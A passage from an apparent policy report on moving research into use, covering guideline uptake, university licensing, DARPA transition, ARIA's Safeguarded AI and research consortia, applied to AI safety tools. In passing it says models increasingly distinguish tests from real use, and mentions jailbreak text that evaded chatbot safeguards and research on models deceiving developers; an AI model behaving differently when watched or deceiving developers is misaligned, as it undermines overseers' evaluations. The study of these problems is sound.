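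Experts are sometimes right to wait for a large trial. *Misleading meta-analysis*, a 1995 editorial, describes how pooled results from small trials of magnesium after heart attacks looked so good that some researchers wanted doctors to start using it immediately. A very large trial then found no benefit.

### How far guidelines change behaviour

Sending doctors a guideline has a small effect. *Comparing a Mobile Decision Support System Versus the Use of Printed Materials* cites a 2004 review by Jeremy Grimshaw and colleagues, which found that printed materials alone raised the share of patients getting the recommended care by a median of 8.1 percentage points, with results ranging from 3.6 to 17. Reviews in 2012 found similar results. *Developing a checklist for guideline implementation planning* reports that a Cochrane review of 45 studies also found a small effect. It adds that mailed summaries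 may work when they carry one clear message about a simple change.

Putting more effort into changing how doctors practise doesn't guarantee a bigger change. *How are generalist doctors made aware, on an ongoing basis* describes a trial that combined visits to doctors, audit and feedback, and computer reminders. Of the trial's main outcomes, only the prescribing of one type of blood pressure drug improved significantly.

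*Strategies for the implementation of clinical practice guidelines in public health* brought together 36 systematic reviews of 30 strategies. It classed only the care pathway as generally effective on its own in changing how care is delivered. A care pathway builds the recommended steps into the plan for treating a patient. The underlying studies differed too much for a firm ranking, but the result supports Deng and colleagues' advice to build safety work into an AI company's launch decisions.

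### When surgeons had good reason to ignore a trial

When doctors don't follow a trial's findings, it may be because they know of other evidence. *Surgical implementation gap* (Schmidtke, Evison and colleagues, 2022) examined six publicly funded surgical trials in England, each with a clear practical finding, and used hospital records from 2001 to 2020 to check whether surgeons had acted on it.

Practice moved in the recommended direction for three of the trials. Surgeons took a decade to change how they fed patients after a stroke, but they began resurfacing more kneecaps during knee replacements before the results supporting this came out. They changed how they repaired the aorta as evidence accumulated from several sources.

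Practice did not follow the other three trials. One trial found surgery better than conservative treatment for varicose veins, and another favoured laser treatment, but later research superseded both. The third favoured surgery for acid reflux, but surgical referrals fell as more patients had medical treatment instead.

In interviews with 25 people, including trial investigators and surgeons, the only reason consistently given for practice changing slowly or not at all was other evidence. Schmidtke and colleagues conclude that systematic failure to respond to evidence "is no longer apparent", at least in planned surgery in England. Six trials are too few to establish that, and people can easily find a respectable reason afterwards for something they did out of habit. In the team's earlier study of emergency surgery, one operation stayed common even though a trial had favoured a less invasive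 treatment. But the newer study is a good reason to be careful about calling a company backward for ignoring one impressive paper on AI safety.

### Guidelines that change with the evidence

Writers update a living guideline whenever important new evidence appears, instead of every few years. The World Health Organization's guideline on COVID-19 drugs worked this way. In November 2020, the organisation conditionally recommended against the antiviral drug remdesivir for patients in hospital. In April 2022, after a new trial, it conditionally recommended the drug for people with milder illness who were at high risk of needing hospital care.

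Updating reviews frequently takes a lot of work. In 2009, Rennie and Chalmers thought that no organisation, including Cochrane, had solved the problem of keeping them up to date.

AI guidelines would need updating even more often, because the models change. Streptokinase trials from 1973 are still relevant to patients today, but a filter's results on an old model may not apply to its successor. Combining old and new results could therefore mislead, so it would usually be better to repeat the tests on the new model and replace the old figures, which is much easier with software than with patients.

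### What AI engineers have to read

Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) wrote the *International AI Safety Report 2026* for policymakers. They describe an "evidence dilemma" in which governments may entrench measures that don't work if they act early, or leave people exposed to serious harm if they wait. Outside experts, companies and nominees from more than 30 countries and international organisations commented on drafts. The report is the nearest thing AI safety has to a broad medical review, but it contains no specific policy recommendations or instructions for engineers on how to set up a safeguard.

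The US standards agency, NIST, published its AI Risk Management Framework in January 2023. It is voluntary and applies to almost any organisation that builds or uses AI. A 2024 companion on generative AI lists more than 200 suggested actions, such as testing a system with hostile inputs. Engineers still have to decide which attacks to run and how many failures to accept.

Developers' technical guides are the most practical. OpenAI, for example, has advised its customers to screen content with its free moderation tool, limit the length of inputs, try to break their own applications and have people review outputs where mistakes would be serious. But developers have a conflict of interest when they give advice about their own products, and it would bar them from voting on a medical guideline panel.

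| Publication | Main readers | Formal grades for evidence? | Tells an engineer what to do? |
|---|---|---|---|
| *International AI Safety Report 2026* | Policymakers | No, though it discusses gaps in the evidence | No |
| NIST's framework and companion | Organisations managing AI risks | No | In general terms |
| Developers' technical guides | Customers building on a company's models | No | Yes, for that company's products |

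The Singapore Consensus doesn't provide this guidance either, since it is mainly about what researchers should study next. An engineer can therefore find out what the risks are and which safeguards to apply, but will struggle to find independent advice on whether those safeguards work.

### A guideline for one safety method

Suppose a panel wanted to write a guideline on filters for customer service chatbots. A useful one would contain:

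- **The decision.** Should a company that builds a chatbot on another firm's model add a filter, or rely on the model's own refusals?
- **The expected results.** These would include attacks blocked, false alarms per 10,000 ordinary requests, delay and cost, each with a certainty rating.
- **The recommendation.** The panel would say how strong it is and when it does not apply.
- **Instructions.** Engineers need default settings, a working example and a short test to confirm that the filter is running.
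- **An expiry rule.** The panel would list the models and attacks covered, and say what would trigger an update, such as a new model or a successful new attack.
- **The writers' interests.** Readers should be able to see who voted and who employs them.

The evidence for such a guideline is better than medicine's in one way. Researchers can send a chatbot the same requests with and without the filter, so they know that the filter caused any difference. But most results do not transfer easily to other settings. Anthropic's figures for its constitutional classifiers come from its own tests and concern help with dangerous weapons, so a bank worried about leaking customer records would have to treat them as indirect evidence. Studies of other filters often use different attacks, models and definitions of success. Bengio and colleagues also report that models increasingly distinguish tests from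 real use, which is another reason to lower certainty when a result depends on how the model behaves.

There are probably too few comparable studies to recommend one filter over another, or to estimate how many attacks a filter would stop for a given company. A panel could still conditionally recommend using a filter and firmly advise the company to test it on its own traffic. Where a failure could kill many people and the filter is cheap, some panel members would want a strong recommendation despite weak evidence. Guyatt allows this in special circumstances, but the panel would have to say openly that it was basing the recommendation on the size of the danger.

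To support a stronger guideline, several independent laboratories could agree on a protocol and test the main filters on the same models, using the same harmless requests and the same attacks, some of them kept secret.

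## Paying for the stage between university research and product

A guideline can only recommend a safeguard that somebody has turned into working software. Universities seldom have money for that work, which falls between research grants and private investment, a gap known as the "valley of death". American universities have faced this gap for decades with drugs, sensors and materials. US law lets them own what their researchers invent with public money and license it to companies.

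### From invention to product

Before 1980 the US government usually kept the rights to inventions it had paid for. According to the National Research Council's *Managing University Intellectual Property in the Public Interest* (2011), the government had accumulated 30,000 patents and licensed only about 5 per cent of them to companies. Some universities could keep the rights under agreements with two of the main research funders, but other agencies decided case by case. The Bayh-Dole Act of 1980 let universities and small companies keep the rights to their inventions whichever agency had funded them.

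An invention now goes through roughly these steps:

1. The researcher reports it to the university's technology transfer office, which has two months to tell the funding agency.
2. The office considers whether it can get a patent and whether any company would want the invention. It usually has two years to decide whether to keep ownership.
3. If it does, it normally applies for a patent within a year.
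4. The office looks for a company to take a licence, which is permission to use the invention in return for fees, a share of sales (royalties) or shares in the company. An exclusive licence shuts out every other company.
5. The company tries to turn the invention into a product. The university pays the inventor part of any income and must spend the rest on research and education.

AUTM, the association of the people who run these offices, surveys its members every year. Its *Driving the Innovation Economy* reports that in 2024 American institutions spent $109.7 billion on research and their staff disclosed 26,196 inventions. The table shows what happened at the later stages. The table's 2025 figures also come from AUTM, but are quoted from two groups that campaign for the Act. These are the Association of American Universities (AAU), in Agarwal's article *From Lab to Marketplace*, and the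 Bayh-Dole Coalition, in *About the Bayh-Dole Act*.

| Stage | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| New US patent applications | 14,432 | 13,729 |
| Licences and options (rights to take a licence later) | 9,507 | 10,277 |
| New companies | 941 | 1,095 |
| New products | 775 | 761 |

The 775 products equal 3 per cent of the 26,196 inventions, but this is not a success rate, because the products of 2024 came from inventions of earlier years and one invention can lead to several licences. Measuring the success rate would require following the same inventions over time.

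The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, has better data on one early step. GAO's *Technology Transfer* (2026) covers about 50,000 inventions that universities, companies and other recipients of federal money disclosed in fiscal years 2020 to 2024. The recipients kept 56 per cent, declined to keep 21 per cent and were still deciding about 18 per cent. Most of the rest were biological materials and research tools that they left unpatented.

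The 21 per cent will probably rise as recipients decide on the remaining inventions. They had declined 27 per cent of the inventions from 2020 and were undecided on 8 per cent, but had declined only 13 per cent of those from 2024 and were undecided on 38 per cent.

In 72 per cent of refusals, the recipient gave low commercial potential as the reason, which usually meant that it did not expect to find a company to develop the invention. In another 10 per cent, the recipient thought it could not patent the invention. An invention with low commercial potential can still be useful. For example, a cheap test that made every company's AI model a little safer might well have no buyers.

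### Where the money runs out

Most university inventions are far from finished when companies license them. Jensen and Thursby (2001), in *Proofs and Prototypes for Sale*, surveyed the transfer offices of 62 American universities about their work from 1991 to 1995. Of the inventions they licensed, 48 per cent were a proof of concept without a prototype, another 29 per cent had a prototype that worked only on a laboratory scale, and 12 per cent were ready for use. Only 22 per cent of licences attracted more than one bidder, and about 60 per cent of disclosed inventions had no licence.

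The survey is old and relies on managers' estimates, but the problem persists. A group representing small businesses told GAO that its members find funding this stage harder than complying with the government's reporting rules.

The managers also thought that 71 per cent of the licensed inventions needed further work by the inventor to succeed, which affects how a company should pay. Suppose an invention has no chance of success without six more months of the inventor's time, and a 30 per cent chance with it. A $50,000 fee on signing gives the inventor no reason to do the work, because the money arrives either way. A royalty worth $500,000 if the product succeeds makes those six months worth $150,000 on average. Jensen and Thursby show that paying for more research at the university does not solve the problem by itself, because that money does not depend on the product's success either.

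Few inventions were ready for use, and most of those were software or laboratory materials. Software can therefore avoid some of the costs of this stage, such as the cost of working out how to manufacture a product, but it still needs engineering before a company can rely on it.

### Grants, centres and training

The best evidence on how to fund this stage comes from the US Small Business Innovation Research programme, which gives small companies a first grant to test an idea and lets the winners compete for a larger one. At the Department of Energy, officials ranked the applicants in each competition without knowing how many would get money. *Financing Innovation* (Howell, 2017) compared companies just above the funding cut-off with those just below it. The two groups should have been much alike except for the grant, so a difference in their later outcomes was probably due to the money.

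An early grant roughly doubled a company's chance of later raising venture capital, which is money from investors who buy shares in risky young companies. In *Financing Constraints as Barriers to Innovation* (Howell, 2014), an earlier version of the study, a $150,000 grant raised that chance from 10 to 19 per cent. At that rate, eleven grants costing $1.65 million in total would lead to about one extra company with venture capital. The share of companies with any revenue also rose, from 52 to 63 per cent.

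Howell concludes that the companies used the grant money to show that their technology worked. Oscilla Power, for example, won a grant in May 2011 to test a device that generates electricity from waves, and raised $1.6 million from investors that November. Its chief executive said the tests had helped. Investors would have learned little about a company's quality from the grant itself, because the officials' rankings did not predict which companies would do well.

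The second grants, of about $1 million, had almost no measurable effect. *Mechanisms and Impacts of Innovation Policy*, Howell's NBER summary of this and later research, gives one reason. Nearly 40 per cent of first-round winners never applied for a second grant, and a disproportionate number of those had already found venture capital. In an Air Force programme the summary also describes, winning helped companies that could propose any technology but not those competing on narrow topics. Funders may therefore do better to let applicants propose what needs building.

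Venture capital is only a step towards getting research into use. *Nurturing America's Seed Fund* (Issues in Science and Technology, 2026), by three researchers who helped review the programme for the National Academies, says the hardest part often comes after both grants, when the company has to find a customer, an investor or a buyer. Grant funding can also stop for political reasons. Congress let the programme lapse for more than six months, then in April 2026 renewed it until September 2031.

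Other schemes help before a company exists. Proof-of-concept centres give university researchers money and advice to build a prototype and find out who might want it. The Kauffman Foundation (2008) examined two of them, at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and the University of California San Diego. *On the economic impact of university proof of concept centers* (Hayter and Link, 2015) identified at least 32 American universities that had opened one, and found that universities formed more companies per year after opening a centre. The centres may not have caused the increase, since a university may open one because its staff are already becoming more interested in business. *Paths towards commercialization* (Bailey, Reingold and colleagues, 2025) followed 275 medical technologies and found more licences among those that got more support, though the centres may have given more to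 the projects that looked best.

A European study deals with this problem better. The European Research Council offers up to €150,000 over 18 months to scientists it has already funded, so that they can explore uses for their results. *The impact of public funding on science valorisation* (Munari and Toschi, 2021) compared 242 projects that received this money with 204 that applied and were refused, adjusting statistically for differences between the two groups. The grants improved every outcome examined, including licences, new companies, joint research with industry and further funding. The effect tended to be larger for scientists early in their careers. However, the scientists reported their own results, and those who had succeeded may have been more willing to respond.

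I-Corps, a training programme run by the US National Science Foundation (NSF), is meant to help people find out whether anyone wants an invention before they spend much on it. NSF's *I-Corps Biennial Report* (2023) describes how a scientist, a would-be founder and an experienced business mentor usually interview at least 100 possible customers and partners over seven weeks. They then decide whether the technology suits a market, answering "yes", "no" or "not yet". NSF counts a "no" as a success because it can save years of work.

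NSF (2025) reports that 3,231 teams had taken the national course by the end of fiscal year 2024. It links 52 per cent of them to new companies, which had raised $7.01 billion. Without a comparison group, these totals don't show how many of the companies would have started without the course. About a tenth of the teams came from small-business grant programmes and so were already companies. An independent evaluation that NSF commissioned in 2013 judged a study with a comparison group feasible and recommended one, but the 2025 report still gives only totals.

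The evidence is strongest for small early grants. The case for I-Corps rests more on common sense, since talking to a hundred potential customers takes little time and money compared with building something nobody wants.

### How much credit the Bayh-Dole Act deserves

Among the Act's supporters, AUTM estimates that university licensing contributed up to $1 trillion to the American economy between 1996 and 2020, and the Bayh-Dole Coalition lists Google among the innovations the Act made possible. Such figures include everything that followed from a licence and don't subtract what would have happened without the Act.

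The comparison with the government's 5 per cent is also misleading. The legal scholar Rebecca Eisenberg pointed out in the 1990s that many of the government's patents covered defence inventions that contractors could have kept but chose not to. Few companies were likely to want those.

The economist David Mowery and several colleagues have argued that much of the transfer would have happened anyway. University patenting was already growing before 1980, and medical research and court decisions in favour of patents on biology increased it further. The National Research Council adds that licensing is only one of eight ways knowledge leaves a university. The others include publications, consulting and students who take jobs in industry. A 1994 survey of manufacturers found patents and licences relatively unimportant among them.

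The basic technique for splicing genes supports Mowery's side. Stanford University licensed it to hundreds of companies, none of them exclusively, and earned more than $200 million. Biologists had already published the technique and companies were eager to use it, so the licence mainly added a charge. An untested drug is different, because a company may have to spend hundreds of millions of dollars on trials and won't do so if a rival can copy the result. Jensen and Thursby's survey suggests that many university inventions also need someone to invest in developing them, though seldom on that scale.

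If a company with an exclusive licence loses interest or develops the invention badly, nobody else can try. Jensen and Thursby mention a glaucoma treatment from Columbia University whose inventor and licensee seem to have disagreed about how to develop it. The Bayh-Dole Act lets the government "march in" and license such an invention to someone else, but the government has never done so (AAU, 2025). Campaigners have also wanted to use this power against high drug prices. GAO reports estimates that this would affect only a small number of drugs, because most have patents that the Act does not cover.

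So the Act probably helped some inventions that needed heavy investment and did little for techniques that companies could already use. What Works Growth, a British centre that reviews evidence on economic policy, says the evidence is inconclusive on who should own university inventions.

In 2025 the US commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, proposed that the government take half of what universities earn from licences. The proposal reflects an old complaint that taxpayers pay twice, once for the research and again for the product. The Association of American Universities (AAU) calls it an "innovation tax" and says it would stifle new products, but the only evidence AAU offers is a survey of a coalition that campaigns for the Act.

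In Jensen and Thursby's survey, each university's five best-earning inventions brought in 78 per cent of its licence income, so most of the charge would fall on a few successes. If the charge left the inventor's share alone, inventors would have the same reason to help. Transfer offices would have less money for the many inventions that earn little, and might turn down more of them.

### Which AI safety methods have paying customers

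Patents are seldom the reason a safety method goes unused. Researchers usually publish their methods, often with the code, so a company that wants to try debate or a linear probe can work from the paper. Recipients of federal money also told GAO that copyright or trade secrecy can suit software better than a patent.

AI safety lacks money for the engineering that turns research into a product. The code behind a paper typically only has to run one set of experiments on a few models. Before a company can depend on it, someone has to connect it to the software that serves customers, test it on long documents, reduce the false alarms and repeat much of this for each new model. Frontier developers pay their own staff to do this for methods they have chosen, as Anthropic did with constitutional classifiers. A university group has usually spent its grant by the time the paper appears, and its students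 need to write the next paper.

Some researchers have founded companies to do this work. Protection against attacks has the clearest market, because customers will pay to avoid attacks that could leak their data or embarrass them in public. Yaron Singer, a computer scientist at Harvard, helped found Robust Intelligence in 2019 to test AI systems and block hostile inputs, and the network equipment company Cisco bought it in 2024. Zico Kolter, Matt Fredrikson and Andy Zou of Carnegie Mellon University founded Gray Swan after showing in 2023 that automatically generated text could get round the safeguards of several leading chatbots. Gray Swan sells attack testing and filters, and Anthropic has used its tests to measure how well new models resist hidden instructions.

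Interpretability has attracted investors, but demand for it is less certain. Goodfire, an interpretability company co-founded by a former Google DeepMind interpretability researcher, raised $50 million in April 2025 from investors including Anthropic. It has worked with the Arc Institute, a biology research centre, to study what a model trained on DNA had learned, and with the Japanese internet company Rakuten to detect personal information in customers' messages. Neither project is mainly about preventing AI models from deceiving people. Such a company may still develop tools that safety researchers can use, but its customers' needs will influence which tools it builds first.

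Tests for deception and dangerous abilities have few possible buyers. Apollo Research, which looks for signs that models deceive their developers, began in 2023 as a grant-funded non-profit. OpenAI and Anthropic have published its findings alongside new models. METR, a non-profit that also tests frontier models, does not accept payment from developers for its evaluations because it wants to stay independent. Grants can therefore be the better source of money even when a customer is willing to pay.

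The number of buyers matters as much as their willingness to pay. Suppose keeping a safety tool working with the latest models costs $2 million a year. If 1,000 companies need it, each can pay $2,000. If only five frontier developers can use it, each has to pay $400,000, and if the code is public, each may wait for a rival to pay. Venture investors are unlikely to fund a company with five possible customers, all of whom could build the tool themselves. Debate and changes to pre-training face this problem because only frontier developers can use them.

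Howell's results suggest giving a university team a small grant to show that its method works on a current model with public weights. The team would compare the method with a strong baseline and measure its costs. Her results apply only loosely here, because the grants she studied went to companies that could look for investors afterwards. The European grants are a closer precedent for methods without a market, since they go to scientists and can support social as well as commercial uses.

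A prototype grant ends, but a safety tool needs maintenance for as long as people use it. NSF has a separate programme, Pathways to Enable Open-Source Ecosystems, for building lasting organisations around freely available research products. Such an organisation suits a public safety tool better than a start-up does, provided someone keeps funding it after the grant ends.

Companies could pay for more of this work at universities, but they might want to control the results. Howell and colleagues found that when American researchers lost federal funding, they published less and became twice as likely to appear as inventors on patents, partly because they turned to private funders. An AI company that sponsors safety research could insist on similar control. Patents are not currently an obstacle in this field, but secrecy would then become one. The contract should therefore specify what the researchers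 may publish and whether they may release the code.

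## Handing military research over to its users

Auditors have complained for twenty years that new American military technology stalls between the laboratory and the forces. The same government pays for the research and buys the finished product, but through different offices, and the office that pays for the research cannot make the other one buy.

### Research on a deadline

The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) is the best known of the research offices. The US government set it up in 1958, a year after the Soviet Union launched the first satellite. Its budget for 2026 is $4.3 billion.

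DARPA's programme managers have unusual freedom. Each one thinks up a research programme, sets its goals and oversees the universities and companies that do the work. Managers typically serve less than five years, according to DARPA's *Program Managers*. In 2016 DARPA had about 100 managers running some 250 programmes, which lasted three to five years on average. The deadlines create urgency, and DARPA can drop a weak idea fairly easily.

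When a programme ends, DARPA spends the money on something else and the people who ran the programme usually leave. DARPA warned readers of its archive that these people might no longer be available to answer questions. DARPA is also not responsible for buying equipment. The army, navy and air force decide whether to spend their own money on what DARPA has developed.

### The gap in the middle of the scale

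Engineers rate how close a technology is to practical use on a scale called technology readiness levels, which NASA devised and the US Department of Defense later adopted.

| Level | What people have shown |
|---|---|
| 1 | The basic scientific principle holds |
| 2 | The principle has a possible practical use |
| 3 | Experiments support the critical parts of the idea |
| 4 | Basic components work together in a laboratory |
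| 5 | More realistic components work together in simulated conditions |
| 6 | A prototype works in conditions close to those of real use |
| 7 | A prototype works in real operating conditions, such as on an aircraft in flight |
| 8 | The finished system passes its tests |
| 9 | The finished system works on real missions |

Research programmes often stop around level 5 or 6. People who buy ships and aircraft want level 7 or higher, because one unproven part can delay everything else. The work between those levels is expensive, and neither the researchers nor the buyers see it as their job.

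The problem is slow funding rather than a general lack of money. GAO's *Defense Research and Engineering* (2026) reports that the department asked for more than $20 billion for science and technology in 2026, and more than $40 billion for advanced components and prototypes. But a project can wait almost two years from proposal to funding. A laboratory that proves a prototype sooner than expected may find that no service has budgeted for the next step. Officials want more freedom to start projects quickly, though the slow process also gives Congress the information it needs to oversee spending.

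Sometimes the buyers take over a technology too early and have to finish developing it while they design the product. GAO described this pattern in 2006, and it continues. GAO's *Weapon Systems Annual Assessment* (2026) found that 18 of 40 programmes that joined a fast track between 2018 and 2025 started with immature technology. The fast track is supposed to take five years. Seven of the eight fast-track programmes GAO examined most recently still had technology that needed more development.

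### What the auditors could count

In *Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency* (2015), GAO tried to find out how often DARPA's work reached users, a step the military calls transition. DARPA had successfully completed 150 programmes in fiscal years 2010 to 2014, but it defined and recorded transition so inconsistently that GAO could not calculate a reliable rate.

GAO instead studied a random sample of ten programmes and identified four factors that helped research reach its users. The most important were demand from the military or from companies, and a link to a subject of lasting interest to DARPA. Both were generally visible when a programme began. The other two, active collaboration with possible users and success in meeting clearly defined technical goals, appeared later. Ten programmes are too few to show how much each factor mattered, and early demand is easier to recognise once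 you know that somebody bought the result.

The auditors also found that DARPA treated transition as a secondary priority. It left the job to programme managers, gave them little training in it and did not regularly check their plans. It had largely stayed out of the department's transition schemes, apart from the small-business grants that the law required. DARPA said the schemes' requirements did not fit programmes of three to five years.

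GAO recommended regular reviews of transition plans, more training and wider release of technical data. The department disagreed, and GAO eventually closed all three recommendations as not implemented. DARPA did move the staff who help with transition into its director's office.

DARPA had a reasonable case for resisting. Its job is to produce radical technology, and requiring every programme to have a customer would exclude ideas that nobody yet knows they want. For example, no armed service had ordered the computer network that grew into the internet.

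Other defence schemes report much better results. In 2013 GAO found that the department's transition programmes claimed an average success rate of over 70 per cent. For 2023, three prototyping programmes reported success in 42 of 50 projects, or 84 per cent. But most such schemes choose fairly mature technology, and in the largest of the three the services typically pay at least half the cost, so they have already shown they want the result. The department also counts a prototype as a success once a service's established programme takes it over, which may be long before any soldier uses it.

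The Rapid Defense Experimentation Reserve, the smallest of the three, reported that 19 of its 23 projects had transitioned, but in 2025 the department proposed to cancel it. Navy officials complained that some projects did not match the navy's priorities. Army officials at first thought the scheme offered "free money", then learned that the department would cut their other research funds to pay for it.

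Two other cases show how much depends on having a receiver. The Joint Fires Network, a system for sharing targeting information between the services, would be useful to all of them, but it was unclear which one should lead the work. The Pentagon's central research office had to develop the prototype itself, and cited the network as an example of something the services had failed to invest in. By contrast, small companies that made mine-detection sensors for uncrewed boats had a finished product. A fund that pays for the first production units until the normal budget can cover them gave the companies money to increase deliveries.

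In February 2026 GAO recommended that Congress let the central research office certify whether the services' budgets match the department's priorities. The office usually has less than two weeks to review those budgets and sees only the main totals. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *GAO* reports that the services said certification would "restrict autonomy to an unacceptable degree". The Senate's draft of the 2026 defence act had proposed a similar change, but without full certification power, according to Defense One (2026).

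The department's Acquisition Transformation Strategy of November 2025 instead gives executives responsibility for whole groups of related weapons, with more freedom to trade performance for speed. It is too early to judge the results, but GAO points out that the department struggled to carry out earlier reforms with the same aim. The average time for a major weapons programme to deliver has risen to more than 12 years.

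The department still cannot say how often research reaches users. In 2022 it agreed on a broader definition of transition, which includes transfer to industry or another agency. In 2024 it set up a group to track transitions. An official estimated that the research office's data covered only 70 to 80 per cent of the services' technology projects.

### A helicopter that hackers could not take over

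DARPA's High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems programme (HACMS) produced research that passed a demanding test and then spread slowly. It used formal methods, in which programmers state exactly what their software must do and write a mathematical proof that it does so, which a computer then checks.

The researchers began with a hobbyist's quadcopter. They rewrote about 80,000 of its 100,000 lines of code and divided the software on its main computer into sealed partitions. A small, mathematically verified program called seL4 kept the partitions apart, so an attacker who broke into one could not reach the others. According to Fisher's *Formal Methods at Scale*, the team proved several properties of the whole system, including that the vehicle would resist malformed or unauthenticated messages and would act on authenticated ones. Less critical code could stay unchanged in its own partition,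 which made the method practical for existing vehicles.

The team then moved on to Boeing's Unmanned Little Bird, a helicopter that can fly with or without a pilot. DARPA's *Revolutionizing Cyber Resiliency for Military Systems* (2025) recounts that Boeing's engineers thought the helicopter was immune to attack, but a team of friendly hackers quickly took control of its flight computer. After the rewrite, the hackers had six weeks to attack it again and failed. DARPA then gave them control of the camera's partition, and they could not break out of it. They failed again during a flight with two test pilots on board, who noticed no difference in how the helicopter flew.

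The proofs cover only the properties the researchers wrote down. *UAV Resilience Against Stealthy Attacks* (2025) points out that HACMS did not consider commands that look harmless but cause a drone to fail.

The armed forces' use of the results is harder to establish. DARPA reports that the tools have "transitioned" to parts of government and industry, and that it has applied them to satellites and self-driving trucks, but it does not name a weapon in regular service that uses them. Shephard Media's *Rockwell Collins selected for cybersecurity work* describes a later contract to apply the technology in support of navy programmes, but the customer was still DARPA, the research agency. In 2025, nine years after the first demonstration, DARPA was still urging the department to adopt the tools quickly.

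HACMS had several features that GAO recommends. Trustworthy Systems' *SMACCM* explains that the team chose the Boeing helicopter as its platform for technology transfer. The team also worked with other possible users in the final phase. But DARPA's account doesn't mention any military service that had promised money to put the software into its own aircraft. The method was also hard to use. DARPA acknowledges that it takes considerable expertise, that the tools are less polished than ordinary ones and that most of the cost comes at the start. Two later programmes have tried to make the method easier to use for engineers who don't specialise in proof.

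### Arranging the handover in advance

These experiences suggest a procedure for research that is meant to have a particular use:

1. **Name the receiving organisation at the start.** It should be the one that will run or buy the result, and someone there should be responsible for it. General interest from several organisations is not enough, as the Joint Fires Network showed.
2. **Agree on the test that the result must pass.** For HACMS, this could have been that hackers with six weeks and control of the camera cannot reach the flight controls. The two sides can put the test in a technology transition agreement, a document that also states what the receiver will do if the result passes. GAO's 2013 report treats such agreements as a key way to hold both sides to account.
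3. **Secure the receiver's budget before the research money ends.** If a programme runs for four years and a budget request takes two, the receiver has to ask for money halfway through, before anyone knows the final result. The agreement should therefore let it spend the money elsewhere if the test fails.
4. **Move people along with the technology.** A receiver that hires one of the researchers, even for a year, has somebody who can repair and adapt the result.

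HACMS shows how the fourth step can miss its target. By the time the programme won an award from DARPA, one former manager was chief scientist at Galois, a contractor on the programme, and another was at the defence company Dynetics, according to Galois' *HACMS Receives Prestigious DARPA “Game Changer” Award*. A third, Kathleen Fisher, was running a DARPA office and later headed a British research agency. These moves took the ideas to other researchers and suppliers, but not to an office that buys aircraft.

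The evidence for the procedure comes from audits and individual cases, and nobody has compared similar programmes with and without it. Early commitment from a user and mature technology both helped in the Rapid Innovation Program, another defence scheme that GAO examined in 2015. The first step suits work that is close to use. For an early idea like debate, a funder would do better to wait until the method works before looking for a receiver.

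### Who will receive Safeguarded AI?

Fisher now runs the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), which Britain modelled partly on DARPA. Its £59 million Safeguarded AI programme began in mid-2024 and is due to finish at the end of 2027. The programme originally aimed to show that AI could do valuable work in places such as power grids under mathematical guarantees of safety. ARIA hoped this would build agreement that developers should deploy powerful AI only behind a "gatekeeper", a system that checks what the AI does against those guarantees.

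The plan has since changed a great deal. Ammann explains in *Safeguarded AI* that AI progressed faster than expected and that timely international agreement on gatekeepers became less likely. ARIA cancelled an £18 million plan to train specialised AI models because it expected ordinary models to acquire the same abilities. It also dropped a second round of projects on physical systems. The programme now builds free tools that help AI agents write and check proofs, and it will demonstrate them mainly in computer security, with HACMS as a precedent.

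ARIA made these changes quickly, which is an advantage of giving programme directors so much freedom. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), David Dalrymple, the director at the time, recalls that he expected to reject every applicant for the training work. He says ARIA's chief executive immediately agreed to his proposal to stop the competition. But an organisation that had planned to use the results of a cancelled project would not have received them.

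Safeguarded AI does the second step well. In its current competition, teams write security software with proofs in eight-week cycles, and a separate team attacks each system. The first step is largely missing. ARIA promises to support the teams "toward real-world adoption", but Ammann names no organisation that has agreed to run their software or maintain the tools after 2027, and lists both as open questions. Applicants in the latest round were due to hear the outcome by 30 November 2026, according to Innovate UK Business Connect's *ARIA* (2026). If their funding ends with the programme, successful applicants have about 13 months to build something and find a user.

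One earlier project came closer. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* describes how the start-up HASH interviewed more than 80 people who work in medicine supply and is now testing its ideas with industrial partners. ARIA could do the same in security. Dalrymple has suggested a mathematically verified firewall for power grids, water systems and air traffic control. A grid operator could agree now on which attacks the firewall must stop and set aside money to install it.

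DARPA's work on AI security has had a clearer recipient. Its GARD programme developed defences against inputs designed to fool AI systems, such as a sticker that makes a camera misread an object, and free tools for testing those defences. In 2024 DARPA began passing the results to the Pentagon's Chief Digital and AI Office, which helps the rest of the department use AI. The military services still have to decide whether to use the tools in their own systems.

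### An AI company can refuse

The main objection to using this model for AI safety is that a frontier AI developer answers to its owners and customers, and can ignore a public research programme altogether. A government has trouble getting even its own army to adopt the results of research it paid for.

ARIA expects the companies to want the tools for their own reasons. Dalrymple argues that developers are eager for difficult new tasks to train their models on, and that a proof checker is hard to cheat because it requires the code to be right in every case. This interest may well get the tools into frontier laboratories, but a company could use them to make its models better at mathematics and programming without using them as a safeguard.

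A stronger reply is that governments also buy and use AI. In 2025 the Pentagon awarded contracts worth up to $200 million each to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. A department that buys AI can agree to be the named receiver of a safety method, pay for a trial on its own systems and require the method in its next contract. Government AI safety institutes could help it write the test.

This works best for methods that the buyer can apply itself, such as a filter or a monitor for an AI agent's actions. A change to pre-training needs the developer's consent, and government contracts are probably too small a part of a frontier developer's business to win that consent. The developer might also supply a safer version to the government and leave its public models unchanged.

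Governments do not always want more safeguards, either. In early 2026 the Pentagon fell out with Anthropic because the company would not let the military use its models for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. A public research programme should therefore look for a receiver that would itself suffer if the AI failed, such as a hospital service or a grid operator. Before the research starts, the programme should find out which failures that receiver would pay to prevent.

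## Sharing research costs among competing companies

The companies that would use a piece of research can also pay for it themselves, but each may wait for a rival to do so. The safety tool in the earlier example costs $2 million a year to maintain and has only five possible buyers. If it is worth $1 million a year to each, no company will pay for it alone, although together they would gain $5 million a year from it. If four of them pay $500,000 each and publish the result, the fifth gets the tool for free. Economists call this free-riding, and every company would rather do it than pay a share.

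A consortium, an organisation that several companies fund jointly, can reduce free-riding by making members agree on their fees before the research starts. In the economic models that Flamm and Wang review in *SEMATECH Revisited*, joint research ventures produce the most useful research when members set their contributions together, and the least when each company sets its own.

Consortia can also save money on work that companies would have done anyway. If the same tool were worth $3 million to each of the five companies, each might spend $2 million building its own, for a total of $10 million. One shared version would cost $2 million. A successful consortium may therefore raise or lower total spending on research. Consortia suit precompetitive research, whose results rivals will share because none expects to win customers by owning them.

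### Two consortia in the chip industry

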